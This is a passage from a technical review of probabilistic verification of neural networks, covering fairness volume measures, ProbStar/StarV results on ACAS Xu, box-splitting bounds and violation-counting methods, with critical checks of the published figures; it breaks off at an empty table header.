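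The grid probably also explains why the researchers call the volume step the bottleneck. With two or three inputs, measuring a polytope should take far less time than finding it. But a grid with ten intervals per input has 1,000 cells in three dimensions, so the program may have to cut a large polytope into hundreds of pieces and measure each one. The researchers used Qhull, a general-purpose geometry package, and suggest Lawrence's formula as a faster replacement. A faster formula wouldn't help much with eleven continuous inputs, because ten intervals per input would then give 100 billion cells.

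Morettin and colleagues learn the density as a tree instead of using an even grid. The tree splits the data on one feature at a time, including yes-or-no features, and assigns a constant density to each resulting box. A sparsely populated area can stay a single box, and the integral is exact for the learned density.

One test of this method used simulated salary data. A network with two hidden layers of eight units used weekly hours, hourly wage and years of experience, but not sex, to predict whether someone earned more than $35,000. In one version of the simulation, women received lower hourly wages. As the accuracy of the network trained on that version rose to 90%, its rate of positive predictions for women fell sharply relative to its rate for men.

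### Results on COMPAS and Adult

Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues report results for two datasets, COMPAS and Adult. COMPAS has 2,363 records with two continuous and two categorical features, and the networks predict whether a defendant's score for the risk of reoffending is above or below 5. Adult has 43,031 records with three continuous and five categorical features, and the networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The protected feature in both is race, which the researchers reduced to white or African American. The networks have three or four hidden layers of eight units.

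The paper describes a third dataset, on health, but gives no results for it. The dataset has eleven continuous and eleven categorical features, which matches the paper's examples of problems that are too large.

The paper also doesn't report polytope counts or running times. For each combination of categories, the estimate Nⁿ/n! gives about 290 to 510 regions for COMPAS and 2,300 to 5,500 for Adult. At the speed Bak and colleagues' tool reached on ACAS Xu, finding the regions for one combination would take less than ten seconds.

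Morettin and colleagues report times for a related task, computing the chance that a small change to an input would change the decision of a network with three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Without early stopping, this took 84 minutes on average on a 28-core machine for the 12 of 100 test points where the chance was above 10%. Their general-purpose solver also handles other kinds of model, so a dedicated star-set program might be much faster.

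Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues compared ordinary training with three alternatives. The first shuffles race among the training records. The second repeatedly deletes records whose predicted class changes when race is flipped, then retrains. The third keeps such records and adds copies with race flipped. The table shows averages over eight networks for each dataset and method. AUC, a measure of predictive quality, is the chance that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

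| Dataset | Training | AUC | WSD | VSD | NP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 0.808 | 0.165 | 0.089 | 0.388 |
| COMPAS | Race shuffled | 0.803 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.213 |
| COMPAS | Records deleted | 0.808 | 0.105 | 0.049 | 0.312 |
| COMPAS | Copies added | 0.806 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.093 |
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.835 | 0.051 | 0.330 | 0.149 |
| Adult | Race shuffled | 0.834 | 0.021 | 0.197 | 0.115 |
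| Adult | Records deleted | 0.833 | 0.024 | 0.185 | 0.089 |
| Adult | Copies added | 0.830 | 0.012 | 0.132 | 0.024 |

(These averages come from the paper's results for individual networks, because its own NP averages for the last two methods repeat the WSD averages by mistake.)

Adding copies worked best overall. It reduced WSD by more than three quarters on both datasets and lowered AUC by at most 0.005. Shuffling race reduced WSD even more on COMPAS but left more than half of the NP, as one would expect if the network had stopped using race itself but still relied on features correlated with it. The paper's main figure is an average reduction in unfairness of 65.4%, but the methods differ too much for a single average to be useful.

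At least one entry looks wrong. For one of the larger Adult networks, adding copies left AUC and WSD unchanged to four decimal places while NP fell from 0.134 to 0.017.

### How much depends on the population model

In a shorter 2023 version, Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues describe VSD as an approximation of WSD for when the population is unknown. Their evidence is that the training method with the lowest WSD also had the lowest VSD in 11 of 16 trials (seven of eight on COMPAS, but only four of eight on Adult).

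The two measures agree even less in size. With ordinary training, VSD is about half of WSD on COMPAS and more than six times WSD on Adult. The Adult networks look much less fair than the COMPAS networks by volume but much fairer by share of people. Plain volume may help in choosing between versions of one network, but it does not reliably show how many people a network treats unfairly.

Choosing a more realistic population doesn't determine whether a program is fair, because several populations may seem reasonable and can give different results. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) tested 13 small decision programs under three population models fitted to the same income data. A program counted as fair if women's chance of a high salary was more than 85% of men's. The paper's tool, FairSquare, which fills regions with boxes, proved 11 programs fair under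 a model that treats all features as independent. Under a model that includes correlations between features, it proved six of those 11 unfair.

The independent model was meant only as a baseline, since a program can hardly be unfair to women if sex is unrelated to everything else. Each of these proofs is still correct for its own population. Three of the programs were tiny neural networks with one or two hidden units. Two of them passed under all three population models, and the third was too hard for the tool.

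An exact volume therefore removes the error from sampling inputs but not the error in the population model. For COMPAS, the second error may well be larger. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues estimated their densities from the data, and anyone who has the 2,363 records can flip race in each one and count how many decisions change. If 16% change, the 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points. A volume computed from a density fitted to the same records could easily be off by more than that.

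The exact method is more useful to an auditor who has the network but not the records and can build a density from census figures. The paper says black-box access is enough, but enumerating regions requires the network's weights.

### Fairness tools that stop short of volume

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) also finds unfair regions exactly, as polyhedra. Its tool, Libra, then estimates the size of each region from its bounding box. In the unit square, the bounding boxes of the three violating polytopes have areas of 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4, which add up to 1/2. The true total is 5/16, and the error can be far larger in higher dimensions.

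Urban and colleagues' networks for German credit data have 17 inputs, too many to compute exact volumes routinely. When they deliberately biased the training data against older people who asked for more than 1,000 euros, the median estimate of the unfair share of the input space for such requests rose from about 7% to 23%. The percentages are rough, but the increase is large enough to show that the tool detects the bias. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also tests fairness, on census data with one to eight inputs, but splits the input space into boxes instead of measuring polytopes.

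*FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2024), a module for the NNV toolbox, is the most direct successor in the star-set family. It takes 100 records from a dataset, flips the sensitive feature in each, and reports the percentage for which the network's decision provably stays the same. This percentage, called the Verified Fairness score, is a share of sampled records rather than a volume. On nine networks for income, credit and bank-marketing data, the scores ranged from 74% to 89%. With 100 records, a score of 89% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so small differences between networks could be due to sampling.

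If only the sensitive feature changes, the set to check is a single input, and running the network once more gives the same answer as a reachability analysis. FairNNV's second test needs star sets because it also lets the numerical features vary by up to ε. In their 2026 paper on NNV3, Tumlin and colleagues report that the score of a network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units fell from 87% at ε = 0.01 to 22% at ε = 0.1. For a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, the time per record rose from 2.6 to 99 seconds over the same range.

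That fall is hard to interpret as unfairness, because a network that ignores sex also fails this test for anyone close enough to the decision boundary. The same problem affects the 2024 paper's most striking result, that networks trained to reduce bias generally scored lower than the originals even though standard fairness statistics had improved. Tumlin and colleagues suggest that the training fails to remove bias in areas with little data. The training may also have moved the decision boundary closer to many of the records.

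Measuring volumes could separate these explanations. Within the neighbourhood of each record, a program could measure the volume of only those inputs for which flipping sex changes the decision. FairNNV already computes exact stars, so the program would need to compute one set of stars for each sex, intersect the two sets pairwise, and then compute volumes.

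## Gaussian inputs: ProbStar on the ACAS Xu networks

A density grid becomes impractical with more than a few inputs. ProbStar ("probabilistic star") avoids the grid by assuming that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Researchers from the star-set group introduced it in 2023 and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. The enumeration step stays the same, but ProbStar adds up the Gaussian probabilities of the violating polytopes instead of their volumes.

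That probability has no simple formula, so ProbStar estimates it by sampling. The result is an exact list of polytopes with estimated weights. On at least one network, the weights add up to far more than direct sampling supports.

### A star whose coefficients have a distribution

Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines a ProbStar as a star set with one extra component. The centre c, the generators V and the constraints Aα ≤ q are as before, but the coefficients α now follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The probability of the ProbStar is

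Pr(Aα ≤ q), where α ~ N(μ, Σ).

The star algorithm needs no other change. Affine layers alter only c and V, so the coefficients keep the same distribution through to the output. Each split adds a constraint that divides a star's probability between the two resulting stars. The violation probability is the sum of the violating polytopes' probabilities.

In the worked example on the unit square, suppose the two inputs are independent Gaussians, each with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/6. The edges of the square are then three standard deviations from the centre, and the square contains 99.5% of the distribution.

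| Violating polytope | Probability, uniform inputs | Probability, Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Upper triangle | 6.25% | 0.77% |
| Lower triangle | 6.25% | 0.77% |
| Trapezium | 18.75% | 6.10% |
| Total | 31.25% | 7.6% |

The total falls by three quarters because the violating inputs are near the edges of the square, where Gaussian inputs are rare. The triangles lose more than the trapezium because they are farther from the centre.

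### Estimating the probability of one polytope

If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is easy to compute as the product of one probability per input. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* uses this product to weigh the boxes in its method. A polytope with slanted sides has no such formula, because the range of one input depends on the others.

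The standard way around this is Alan Genz's method, which fixes one coefficient at a time. In the upper triangle, α₂ must lie between 3/4 and 1, which has a probability of 0.0655. The program draws a random α₂ from that range. If it draws 0.8, the constraints leave α₁ between 0.7 and 0.8, which has a probability of 0.079, so the estimate for the whole triangle is 0.0655 × 0.079 = 0.0052. If it draws 0.9, α₁ can lie between 0.6 and 0.9, and the estimate is 0.0174. The average over many draws approaches the true value of 0.0077. With more inputs, the program fixes one coefficient after another and multiplies the probabilities of their ranges.

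These two draws differ by a factor of three. In other polytopes, a few rare draws can make up most of the average, and a program that misses them will get a value that is much too low. Minimax tilting, a refinement by Zdravko Botev, shifts the distribution of the draws towards the values that contribute most to the average and multiplies each result by a correction factor that keeps the average right. It chooses the shift by solving an optimisation problem that keeps the largest possible result small. The method still works well in more than a hundred dimensions, so having five inputs should not be a problem by itself.

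The weights remain estimates however good the sampling is. ProbStar's developers call a run "exact" when it keeps every region, but two exact runs on the same network can give different probabilities. Partly for this reason, Goubault and Putot (2024) developed a competing method that gives guaranteed bounds, described in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*.

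### Which Gaussian the experiments used

According to Goubault and Putot, each input in the 2023 experiments followed an independent Gaussian centred on the middle of its range, with a standard deviation of one sixth of the range's width. The limits of the input box are therefore three standard deviations from the mean, as in the unit square above.

The 2025 results appear to use the same distribution. *StarV*, the paper by Tran, Choi and colleagues on the tool that implements ProbStar, lists the probability of the input box in each test as 0.986574 for properties 2 and 3 and 0.989244 for property 4. A Gaussian variable falls within three standard deviations of its mean with a probability of about 0.9973. The fifth power of that number is 0.986574, and the fourth power, for the four inputs that vary in property 4, is 0.989244.

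The reported probabilities are therefore fractions of the whole Gaussian's probability mass, not just of the mass inside the box. When every input in the box violates the specification, the correct probability is 0.986574, not 1.

StarV also reports an upper limit on the violation probability when inputs can fall outside the box. It gets this limit by adding the 1.3% of the distribution that lies outside. For property 2 on network 1,6, this raises the upper limit from about 0.000009 to 0.0134, almost all of which comes from inputs that StarV never analyzed. This limit is of little use for ACAS Xu, because the specification doesn't apply outside the box.

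This Gaussian is a convenient choice rather than a description of air traffic. Property 2 allows the intruder to be in any direction, from −π to π, and the Gaussian is centered on the middle of that range, which is straight ahead. This makes an intruder directly ahead 90 times as likely as one directly behind. The violation probabilities below depend on that assumption, and a network that does well under it might do badly if more intruders came from behind.

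### What StarV found

Tran and colleagues ran 90 queries on ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2, 3 or 4. The queries took about 24 hours in total on 16 cores, or 16 minutes each on average, and individual times ranged from five seconds to two hours. They give details for three networks, each with and without filtering, a shortcut that drops sets whose probability is below a threshold.

| Case | Threshold | Output sets | Violating sets | Violation probability | Seconds |
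|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 2, network 1,6 | none | 376,352 | 80,621 | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,287 |
| Property 2, network 1,6 | 10⁻⁵ | 4,874 | 2,662 | 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0538 | 228 |
| Property 3, network 1,7 | none | 500 | 500 | 0.986574 | 7.5 |
| Property 3, network 1,7 | 10⁻⁵ | 190 | 190 | 0.984972 to 0.985307 | 6.6 |
| Property 4, network 1,9 | none | 471 | 471 | 0.989244 | 7.2 |
| Property 4, network 1,9 | 10⁻⁵ | 142 | 142 | 0.989244 | 5.4 |

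Katz and colleagues' original tests included none of these three pairs. In the last four rows, the networks violate the specification on the entire box, so these rows give no evidence of how ProbStar handles a partly safe box.

On network 1,6, more than a fifth of the output sets contain violations, but the total probability of a violation is less than one in 100,000. Counting the violating regions would therefore greatly overstate how likely a violation is.

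StarV seems to spend more time estimating the probabilities of the violating sets than finding the output sets. If we multiply each unfiltered time by the 16 cores and divide by the number of violating sets, we get 0.26, 0.24 and 0.25 seconds of processor time per violating set. Dividing by the number of output sets instead gives 0.05 seconds for network 1,6 and about 0.24 for the other two, so the time seems to depend on the number of violating sets. A quarter of a second is also plausible for a sampling estimate that starts with an optimisation problem. However, three rows are thin evidence, and the paper doesn't time the two steps separately.

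If that is right, measuring a polytope takes longer than finding it when the inputs are Gaussian, whereas finding it should take longer with five uniform inputs. At the speed of Bak and colleagues' tool, enumerating all 376,352 sets would take about nine minutes on one thread, or roughly half a minute on 16. StarV took 21 minutes on 16 cores.

Software matters too, though. The older NNV toolbox took 13,740 seconds to search the same box exhaustively, without computing any probabilities.

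### What filtering saves and what it costs

With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, StarV estimates the probability of each set as it passes through the layers and drops any set below the threshold. A dropped set might have led to violations, so StarV counts its entire probability as a possible violation. The total probability of the remaining violating sets is the lower bound on the probability of violation, and adding the probability of all the dropped sets gives the upper bound.

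On network 1,6, this made the analysis 5.6 times faster, but the upper bound rose to 5.4%, nearly 6,000 times the unfiltered estimate. The dropped sets have a total probability of 0.0538 and each is below 10⁻⁵, so there are at least 5,383 of them. The lower bound stayed closer to the unfiltered estimate, at 43% of it, using only 3% of the violating sets.

Filtering itself takes time because the program has to estimate the probabilities of sets partway through the network, including safe ones. At a quarter of a second per estimate, the filtered run was long enough for about 14,600 estimates. This overhead is also why filtering saved only about a second on network 1,7, which has just 500 output sets.

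A lower threshold would tighten the upper bound, but it might have to be very low. Each dropped set would otherwise have produced at least one output set, so StarV can't drop more than 376,352 of them. To guarantee that their total probability stays below the unfiltered estimate of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, the threshold would have to be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. It might be better to run the approximate star method on each small set before dropping it. If that method proved the set safe, StarV wouldn't have to add its probability to the upper bound.

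The 2023 experiments show the same problem on more networks. Goubault and Putot reprint these results for property 2:

| Network | Unfiltered estimate | Seconds | Filtered bounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,1 | 4.45% | 1,086 | 3.05% to 7.26% | 203 |
| 4,7 | 4.10% | 3,408 | 2.08% to 10.81% | 419 |
| 2,2 | 3.54% | 2,103 | 1.95% to 9.4% | 299 |
| 3,6 | 3.36% | 5,224 | 2.08% to 10.69% | 452 |
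| 3,7 | 0.40% | 2,598 | 0.23% to 7.5% | 331 |
| 4,1 | 0.23% | 1,871 | 0.10% to 7.16% | 305 |
| 2,9 | 0.10% | 4,561 | 0.03% to 10.7% | 505 |
| 1,6 | 0.0019% | 1,424 | 0.0003% to 5.28% | 207 |
| 5,3 | 0.00000018% | 419 | 0.00000016% to 3.26% | 140 |

The unfiltered estimates separate the networks clearly, which a user needs in order to pick the least bad one. The nine filtered intervals all contain the range from 3.05% to 3.26%, so they don't separate any of the networks. They can't show, for example, that network 3,1 is worse than network 5,3, although the unfiltered estimates for those two differ by a factor of about 25 million. Marzari and colleagues' randomised intervals for uniform inputs had the same weakness.

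Filtering can leave even more of the probability undecided when a network has more inputs. The 2023 experiments also included rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units. For one of them, the unfiltered run took more than three and a half hours and found a violation probability of zero. The filtered run took 37 minutes and showed only that the probability was at most 10.5%.

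In its 2026 comparison with probabilistic hulls, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* also lists filtered ProbStar results for these nine ACAS Xu networks. Eight match the table once the probability outside the box is added to the upper bound. For network 1,6, the paper gives a lower bound of 0.28% instead of 0.00028%, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.

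### Ten million samples against 80,621 polytopes

Tran and colleagues checked their results by running each network on ten million random inputs. For property 2 on network 1,6, four inputs violated the specification, a share of 4 × 10⁻⁷. The unfiltered estimate of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ predicts about 91 violations. The paper doesn't discuss the difference.

The difference is too large to be chance. If the expected number of violations were 91, the actual number would usually fall between about 70 and 110, and the chance of getting four or fewer would be around 10⁻³³. Four violations are consistent with a violation probability between about 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ (a 95% confidence interval). The unfiltered estimate is nine times the top of that range.

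The paper's argument that sampling needs too many inputs when violations are rare would hold for network 5,3, but on network 1,6 ten million inputs should have been enough. With 91 expected violations, sampling would give the probability to within about 20%, and it took 223 seconds, compared with 1,287 for the unfiltered analysis.

Unfiltered results for network 1,6 also vary between runs. The 2023 value was 1.87 × 10⁻⁵, twice the 2025 value. Goubault and Putot repeated the analysis on their own computer and got 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ with eight cores, 6.76 × 10⁻⁶ with four and 7.22 × 10⁻⁶ with one. The number of cores has no effect on the true probability, so the spread must come from the computation. Even the lowest of the five values is more than six times the highest probability consistent with the samples.

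Ordinary sampling noise in the weights should be far too small to make the totals differ by a factor of nearly three. If the 80,621 violating sets had similar probabilities and each estimate were typically off by 50%, independently of the others, the errors would mostly cancel and leave the total off by about 0.2%. A much larger difference would require that a few sets with very uncertain estimates make up most of the total, that the errors are correlated, or that the runs found different sets. Numerical trouble in very thin polytopes could be the cause. The sampling test could also be wrong, for instance if it used a different input distribution. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

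A more detailed comparison could reveal regions whose estimated probabilities are badly wrong, at least among the larger ones. StarV could record the activation pattern of every random input, as SpaceScanner does, and compare the share of inputs in each region with the region's estimated probability.

The evidence that the estimates are roughly right is better for networks that fail more often. Goubault and Putot computed guaranteed intervals for the same nine networks, and each interval contains the corresponding 2023 estimate. The interval for network 3,1 runs from 1.65% to 8.79%, so the estimate of 4.45% can't be more than about 2.7 times too high. For all four networks with estimates above 3%, the intervals rule out an error as large as the 23-fold gap on network 1,6. The intervals for the other five are too wide to rule out an error of that size.

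Network 5,3 is the hardest case because it is still unclear whether the reported violation is real. ProbStar's estimate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ could come from a real but extremely small violating set, or from a few spurious polytopes produced by rounding errors in the LPs. Random sampling would need about 550 million inputs on average to hit a set of that size, which would take around three and a half hours at the speed of the StarV test. A much quicker check would be to take a point from the middle of each violating polytope and run the network on it in high precision.

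### An upper bound below the true value

The other disagreement in the StarV table is in the filtered bounds. For property 3 on network 1,7, the upper bound with filtering is 0.985307, below the unfiltered value of 0.986574. Dropping sets can loosen an upper bound but should never push it below the true value.

We know the true value here independently of ProbStar. Goubault and Putot proved that every input in the box gives the violating output, as did all ten million of StarV's random inputs. The violation probability is therefore the probability of the box, 0.986574, and the filtered bound is wrong. The sets that StarV kept and dropped should together account for the whole box, but a probability of 0.0013 is missing, almost four times the amount that the bound allows for all the dropped sets.

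An error of 0.0013 makes no practical difference for a network that fails everywhere, but it means the filtered results are not sound bounds. On a network with a violation probability of one in 100,000, an error of that size could hide every violation.

The 2023 results had larger errors of the same kind. On network 1,7, the unfiltered value was 0.976871, about 1% too low. The filtered bounds, 0.9801 and 0.9804, were also too low and didn't contain the unfiltered value. For property 4 on network 1,9, the unfiltered value of 0.989244 was correct, but the filtered upper bound was below it, at 0.98.

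By 2025, both unfiltered values matched the probability of the box to six digits. A sum of about 500 sampling estimates would not normally be that accurate, so the match may come from a program that caps its total at the probability of the box. Such a program would print the same number even if the estimates added up to too much. The StarV paper doesn't describe a cap, but the filtered result for network 1,9 is also hard to explain without one. The 142 sets that remain after filtering already account for the box's full probability of 0.989244, so without a cap the 329 removed sets would need a combined probability of less than one in a million.

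A similar inconsistency appears outside ACAS Xu. StarV can also analyse systems that run over time, and Tran gives results for a car whose cruise control uses a neural network. One result is the probability that the car gets too close to the one in front at some point within T time steps and stays too close for the next five. This probability is about 0.019 for T = 20 but about 0.012 for T = 30. Anything that happens within 20 steps also happens within 30, so the probability can't fall if both runs start from the same inputs.

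StarV could detect many of these errors itself by estimating the probability of every output set, including the safe ones, and checking that the total equals the probability of the box, which takes one line to compute. For network 1,6, it would have to estimate probabilities for 376,352 sets instead of 80,621. At the speeds estimated above, a single core would need about an hour and a half for every 20,000 extra sets, and the whole check would add roughly 75 minutes on 16 cores.

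## Splitting the input into boxes, or sampling it, on the same problems

The polytopes that make up a violating set have slanted sides, so it takes work to compute their volumes. The main alternative avoids this by splitting the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, and if the inputs are independent, its probability is the product of the probabilities for each input. But boxes fit slanted boundaries badly, and with five inputs it takes an enormous number of them to determine a violation rate precisely. Random sampling needs no geometry and is faster than either method unless violations are very rare.

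### How box splitting works

The method of Boetius and colleagues, for example, starts with the whole input box as the only undecided box and with bounds of 0 and 1 on the violation rate. It then repeats three steps.

1. Take the undecided boxes with the largest probability and compute limits on the network's output over each of them.
2. If the limits show that every input in a box violates the specification, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If they show that no input does, subtract it from the upper bound.
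3. Cut each remaining box in two along one input and put both halves back on the list.

The bounds are valid no matter when the program stops, as they are for an incomplete list of regions. The method doesn't require finding which units are on, so it also works for networks without ReLUs.

How quickly a box can be decided depends on how tight the limits in the first step are. For example, in the box in the unit square where x₁ runs from 3/4 to 1 and x₂ from 1/4 to 1/2, both units are active, so y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at least 1/2. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, so it doesn't account for x₂ cancelling. It puts h₁ between 0 and 1/2 and h₂ between 1/4 and 3/4, which shows only that y lies between 1/4 and 5/4, so the box stays undecided.

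Boetius and colleagues use a better method, CROWN, which bounds the output above and below by affine functions of the input. For each unit that could be on or off, it bounds the ReLU function with one straight line above and one below. Both units are on throughout this box, so CROWN recovers 2x₁ − 1 exactly and the box needs no further splitting.

### Boxes against a slanted boundary

Even perfect limits leave some boxes undecided. Suppose we cut the unit square into boxes of side 2⁻ᵏ, with k at least 2. The boundary of the violating set has a vertical part, at x₁ = 3/4, and two diagonal parts. The vertical part lies along the edges of boxes, so it leaves none undecided. Each diagonal part spans a horizontal distance of 1/4, so it cuts through 2ᵏ⁻² boxes. That makes 2ᵏ⁻¹ undecided boxes, each with an area of 2⁻²ᵏ, for a total undecided area of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.

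| k | Undecided boxes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 28.13% | 34.38% |
| 5 | 16 | 30.47% | 32.03% |
| 10 | 512 | 31.23% | 31.27% |

The bounds converge to 5/16 but never reach it. When they are within one millionth of each other, 262,144 boxes are still undecided. Adding the volumes of the three violating polytopes gives 5/16 directly.

With more inputs, the number of boxes grows much faster. Halving the side of every box halves the undecided volume, but with n inputs it multiplies the number of boxes along the boundary by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Making the undecided volume ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many boxes with two inputs and 10,000 times as many with five.

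### Why an "exact" count needs a grid

Marzari and colleagues named the problem of counting violations #DNN-Verification. Their exact algorithm also halves boxes, but it runs a complete yes-or-no verifier twice on each one, first to check for a violation and then to check for a safe input. If either check finds none, the box is entirely safe or entirely in violation and needs no further splitting.

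This algorithm would never finish on the unit square, because at every size some boxes straddle the diagonals, and for those boxes both answers are yes. The algorithm stops only because the researchers assume that the inputs are discrete. They add that a verifier for continuous inputs would make this assumption unnecessary, but the unit square is a counterexample, because the algorithm never finishes there even with a perfect verifier. In a follow-up paper, the same group concedes that splitting a continuous domain could go on indefinitely.

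The count is therefore exact for a grid of points. With inputs rounded to two decimal places, the unit square has 101² = 10,201 points, of which 3,175 (31.12%) violate the specification. The true rate is 31.25%, and rounding to three decimal places gives 31.24%. These errors are harmless, but a very thin violating set could lie entirely between the grid points and be missed.

Grids also make it easy to misstate a count. Marzari and colleagues write that network 2,7 has at least 23,547 points that violate property 2 at three decimal places. That is 2.35% of 1,001², the size of a grid with two inputs, but the network has five inputs, so the real count must be far higher.

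The exact counter is slow even on small problems. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, it took between 196 and 234 minutes. The estimate Nⁿ/n! gives about 2,000 regions for such a network. Bak and colleagues' star-set tool would list that many in roughly three seconds at the speed it reached on ACAS Xu. With five inputs, the counter hit its 24-hour limit, both on networks of the same size and on ACAS Xu.

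### What the hardness result covers

Marzari and colleagues proved that #DNN-Verification is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that counting problem.

The proof turns a formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The clause "a or b or c" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. The network outputs the sum of the clause values, and an input is a violation if that sum equals the number of clauses. Each satisfying assignment then corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violations also counts the satisfying assignments.

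The network needs an input for every variable, so the result, like the hardness result for polytope volumes, applies as the number of inputs grows. With n fixed at five, Nⁿ/n! grows as the fifth power of the number of units, which is steep but polynomial.

### Two methods that give up certainty

Since exact counting was too slow, Marzari and colleagues built CountingProVe, which produced the wide intervals for property 2 described earlier. It finds some violating inputs by sampling, cuts the box at their median along one input dimension, and keeps one half at random. It repeats this until, after s cuts, the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. Each violating input had a 1 in 2ˢ chance of ending up in that box, so multiplying the count by 2ˢ gives the right total on average.

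One such estimate could be far too high, so the program makes 350 of them, multiplies each by 2^(−0.02), and takes the lowest as the lower end of the interval. By Markov's inequality, each reduced estimate exceeds the true value with a probability of at most 2^(−0.02). The lowest exceeds it only if all 350 do, which has a probability of at most 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Running the same procedure on safe inputs gives the upper end. The paper claims 99% confidence for the whole interval, but each end has up to a 0.8% chance of being wrong, so the proof guarantees only about 98.4%.

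*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced ε-ProVe, which splits boxes but checks each one by sampling instead of with the verifier. It draws 3,500 random inputs from each box and declares the box safe if all of them are safe. If more than 0.5% of a box violated the specification, the chance of seeing no violation would be below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, every box declared safe is therefore at least 99.5% safe, with 99.9% confidence.

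When Boetius and colleagues ran ε-ProVe on network 3,2, it gave an upper bound of 0.00% for the property 2 violation rate after one second, but its guarantee only supports an upper bound of 0.5%. Katz and colleagues had found a violation on that network. Presumably ε-ProVe drew 3,500 safe inputs and accepted the whole box, which its guarantee allows.

### An hour of box splitting on property 2

Boetius and colleagues compared their sound bounds with ProVe_SLR, a faster exact counter that Marzari and two colleagues developed later. The table shows the violation rate for property 2 under uniform inputs.

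| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | ProVe_SLR | ProVe_SLR's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

After an hour, the bounds are less than 0.7 percentage points apart on all three networks, and ProVe_SLR's values lie between them. Boetius and colleagues used a ten-year-old processor with four cores and no graphics card, while the ProVe_SLR times come from a much newer machine that had a graphics card. They also compared their method with ε-ProVe on all 36 networks. On 13 of them, their method found a tighter upper bound in less time, and that bound is certain, whereas ε-ProVe's holds with 99.9% confidence.

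If the number of boxes grows as the fourth power of the precision, running for an hour instead of a minute should shrink the gap by a factor of 60^(1/4), or about 2.8. The gap shrank by a factor of about 2.7 for network 4,3 and 2.6 for network 5,8, which fits the geometry. It shrank by a factor of about 7 for network 4,9, perhaps because most of that network's early gap came from loose output limits and not from the boundary itself. At the fourth-power rate, narrowing the gap on network 4,3 to 0.01 percentage points would take well over a thousand years.

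Bak and colleagues' tool went through every region in this same box in at most seven minutes per network. Measuring the violating polytopes would probably add minutes rather than hours. So for property 2, summing exact volumes should give the violation rate to many digits in less time than box splitting takes to give one or two. Nobody seems to have published that calculation for uniform inputs.

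Neither method handles the largest input boxes well. On property 7, where there are hundreds of millions of regions to enumerate, an hour of box splitting only narrowed the violation rate of network 1,9 to between 0% and 30.45%. For property 8 on network 2,9, the bounds were 0% and 15.23%.

### Problems that suit boxes

Box splitting works best when few inputs vary. In the SpaceScanner robustness study, only two do, so the boundary is a set of lines and halving the gap between the bounds only doubles the work. This helps explain the average time of 21 seconds per problem that Boetius and colleagues reported, with a median of 6 seconds and a maximum of 209. The final bounds were about 0.1 percentage points apart.

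Discrete inputs also suit boxes, because a box that holds a single value can't straddle a boundary. Boetius and colleagues tested this on fairness problems based on US census data, where every input is a category or a whole number. Their tool finished in under 30 minutes with seven inputs, but ran past the one-hour limit with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations.

Network size made little difference in these tests, even with 10,000 units in one layer. It matters more for region enumeration, because the number of regions grows with the number of units, whether or not those units affect the decision. But the larger networks were no more accurate than the small ones, so their decision boundaries may have been just as simple. A task that needs a large network could be harder.

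The tool also proved fairness for a network with two hidden units from FairSquare's tests, taking four or five seconds. FairSquare gave no answer for this network within 15 minutes under either population model with correlated features. Those population models allow impossible inputs, such as a negative age. When Boetius and colleagues clipped the inputs to realistic ranges, the network was unfair under both models.

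### Cutting boxes where the boundary is

Halving a box is crude because the boundary may be far from the middle. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, from April 2026, chooses the cuts by sampling. For each undecided box, the program runs the network on random inputs and keeps mostly those whose outputs are close to the threshold between safe and unsafe. It fits a regression tree to these inputs, which divides the box into smaller boxes that follow the boundary more closely. CROWN then checks each new box. The paper calls the boxes probabilistic hulls.

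The tests use Gaussian inputs and nine ACAS Xu networks on property 2, and the main comparison is with ProbStar's filtered mode. The gap is the upper bound minus the lower bound, in percentage points.

| Network | Violation probability from hulls | Gap | Seconds | ProbStar's gap | ProbStar's seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
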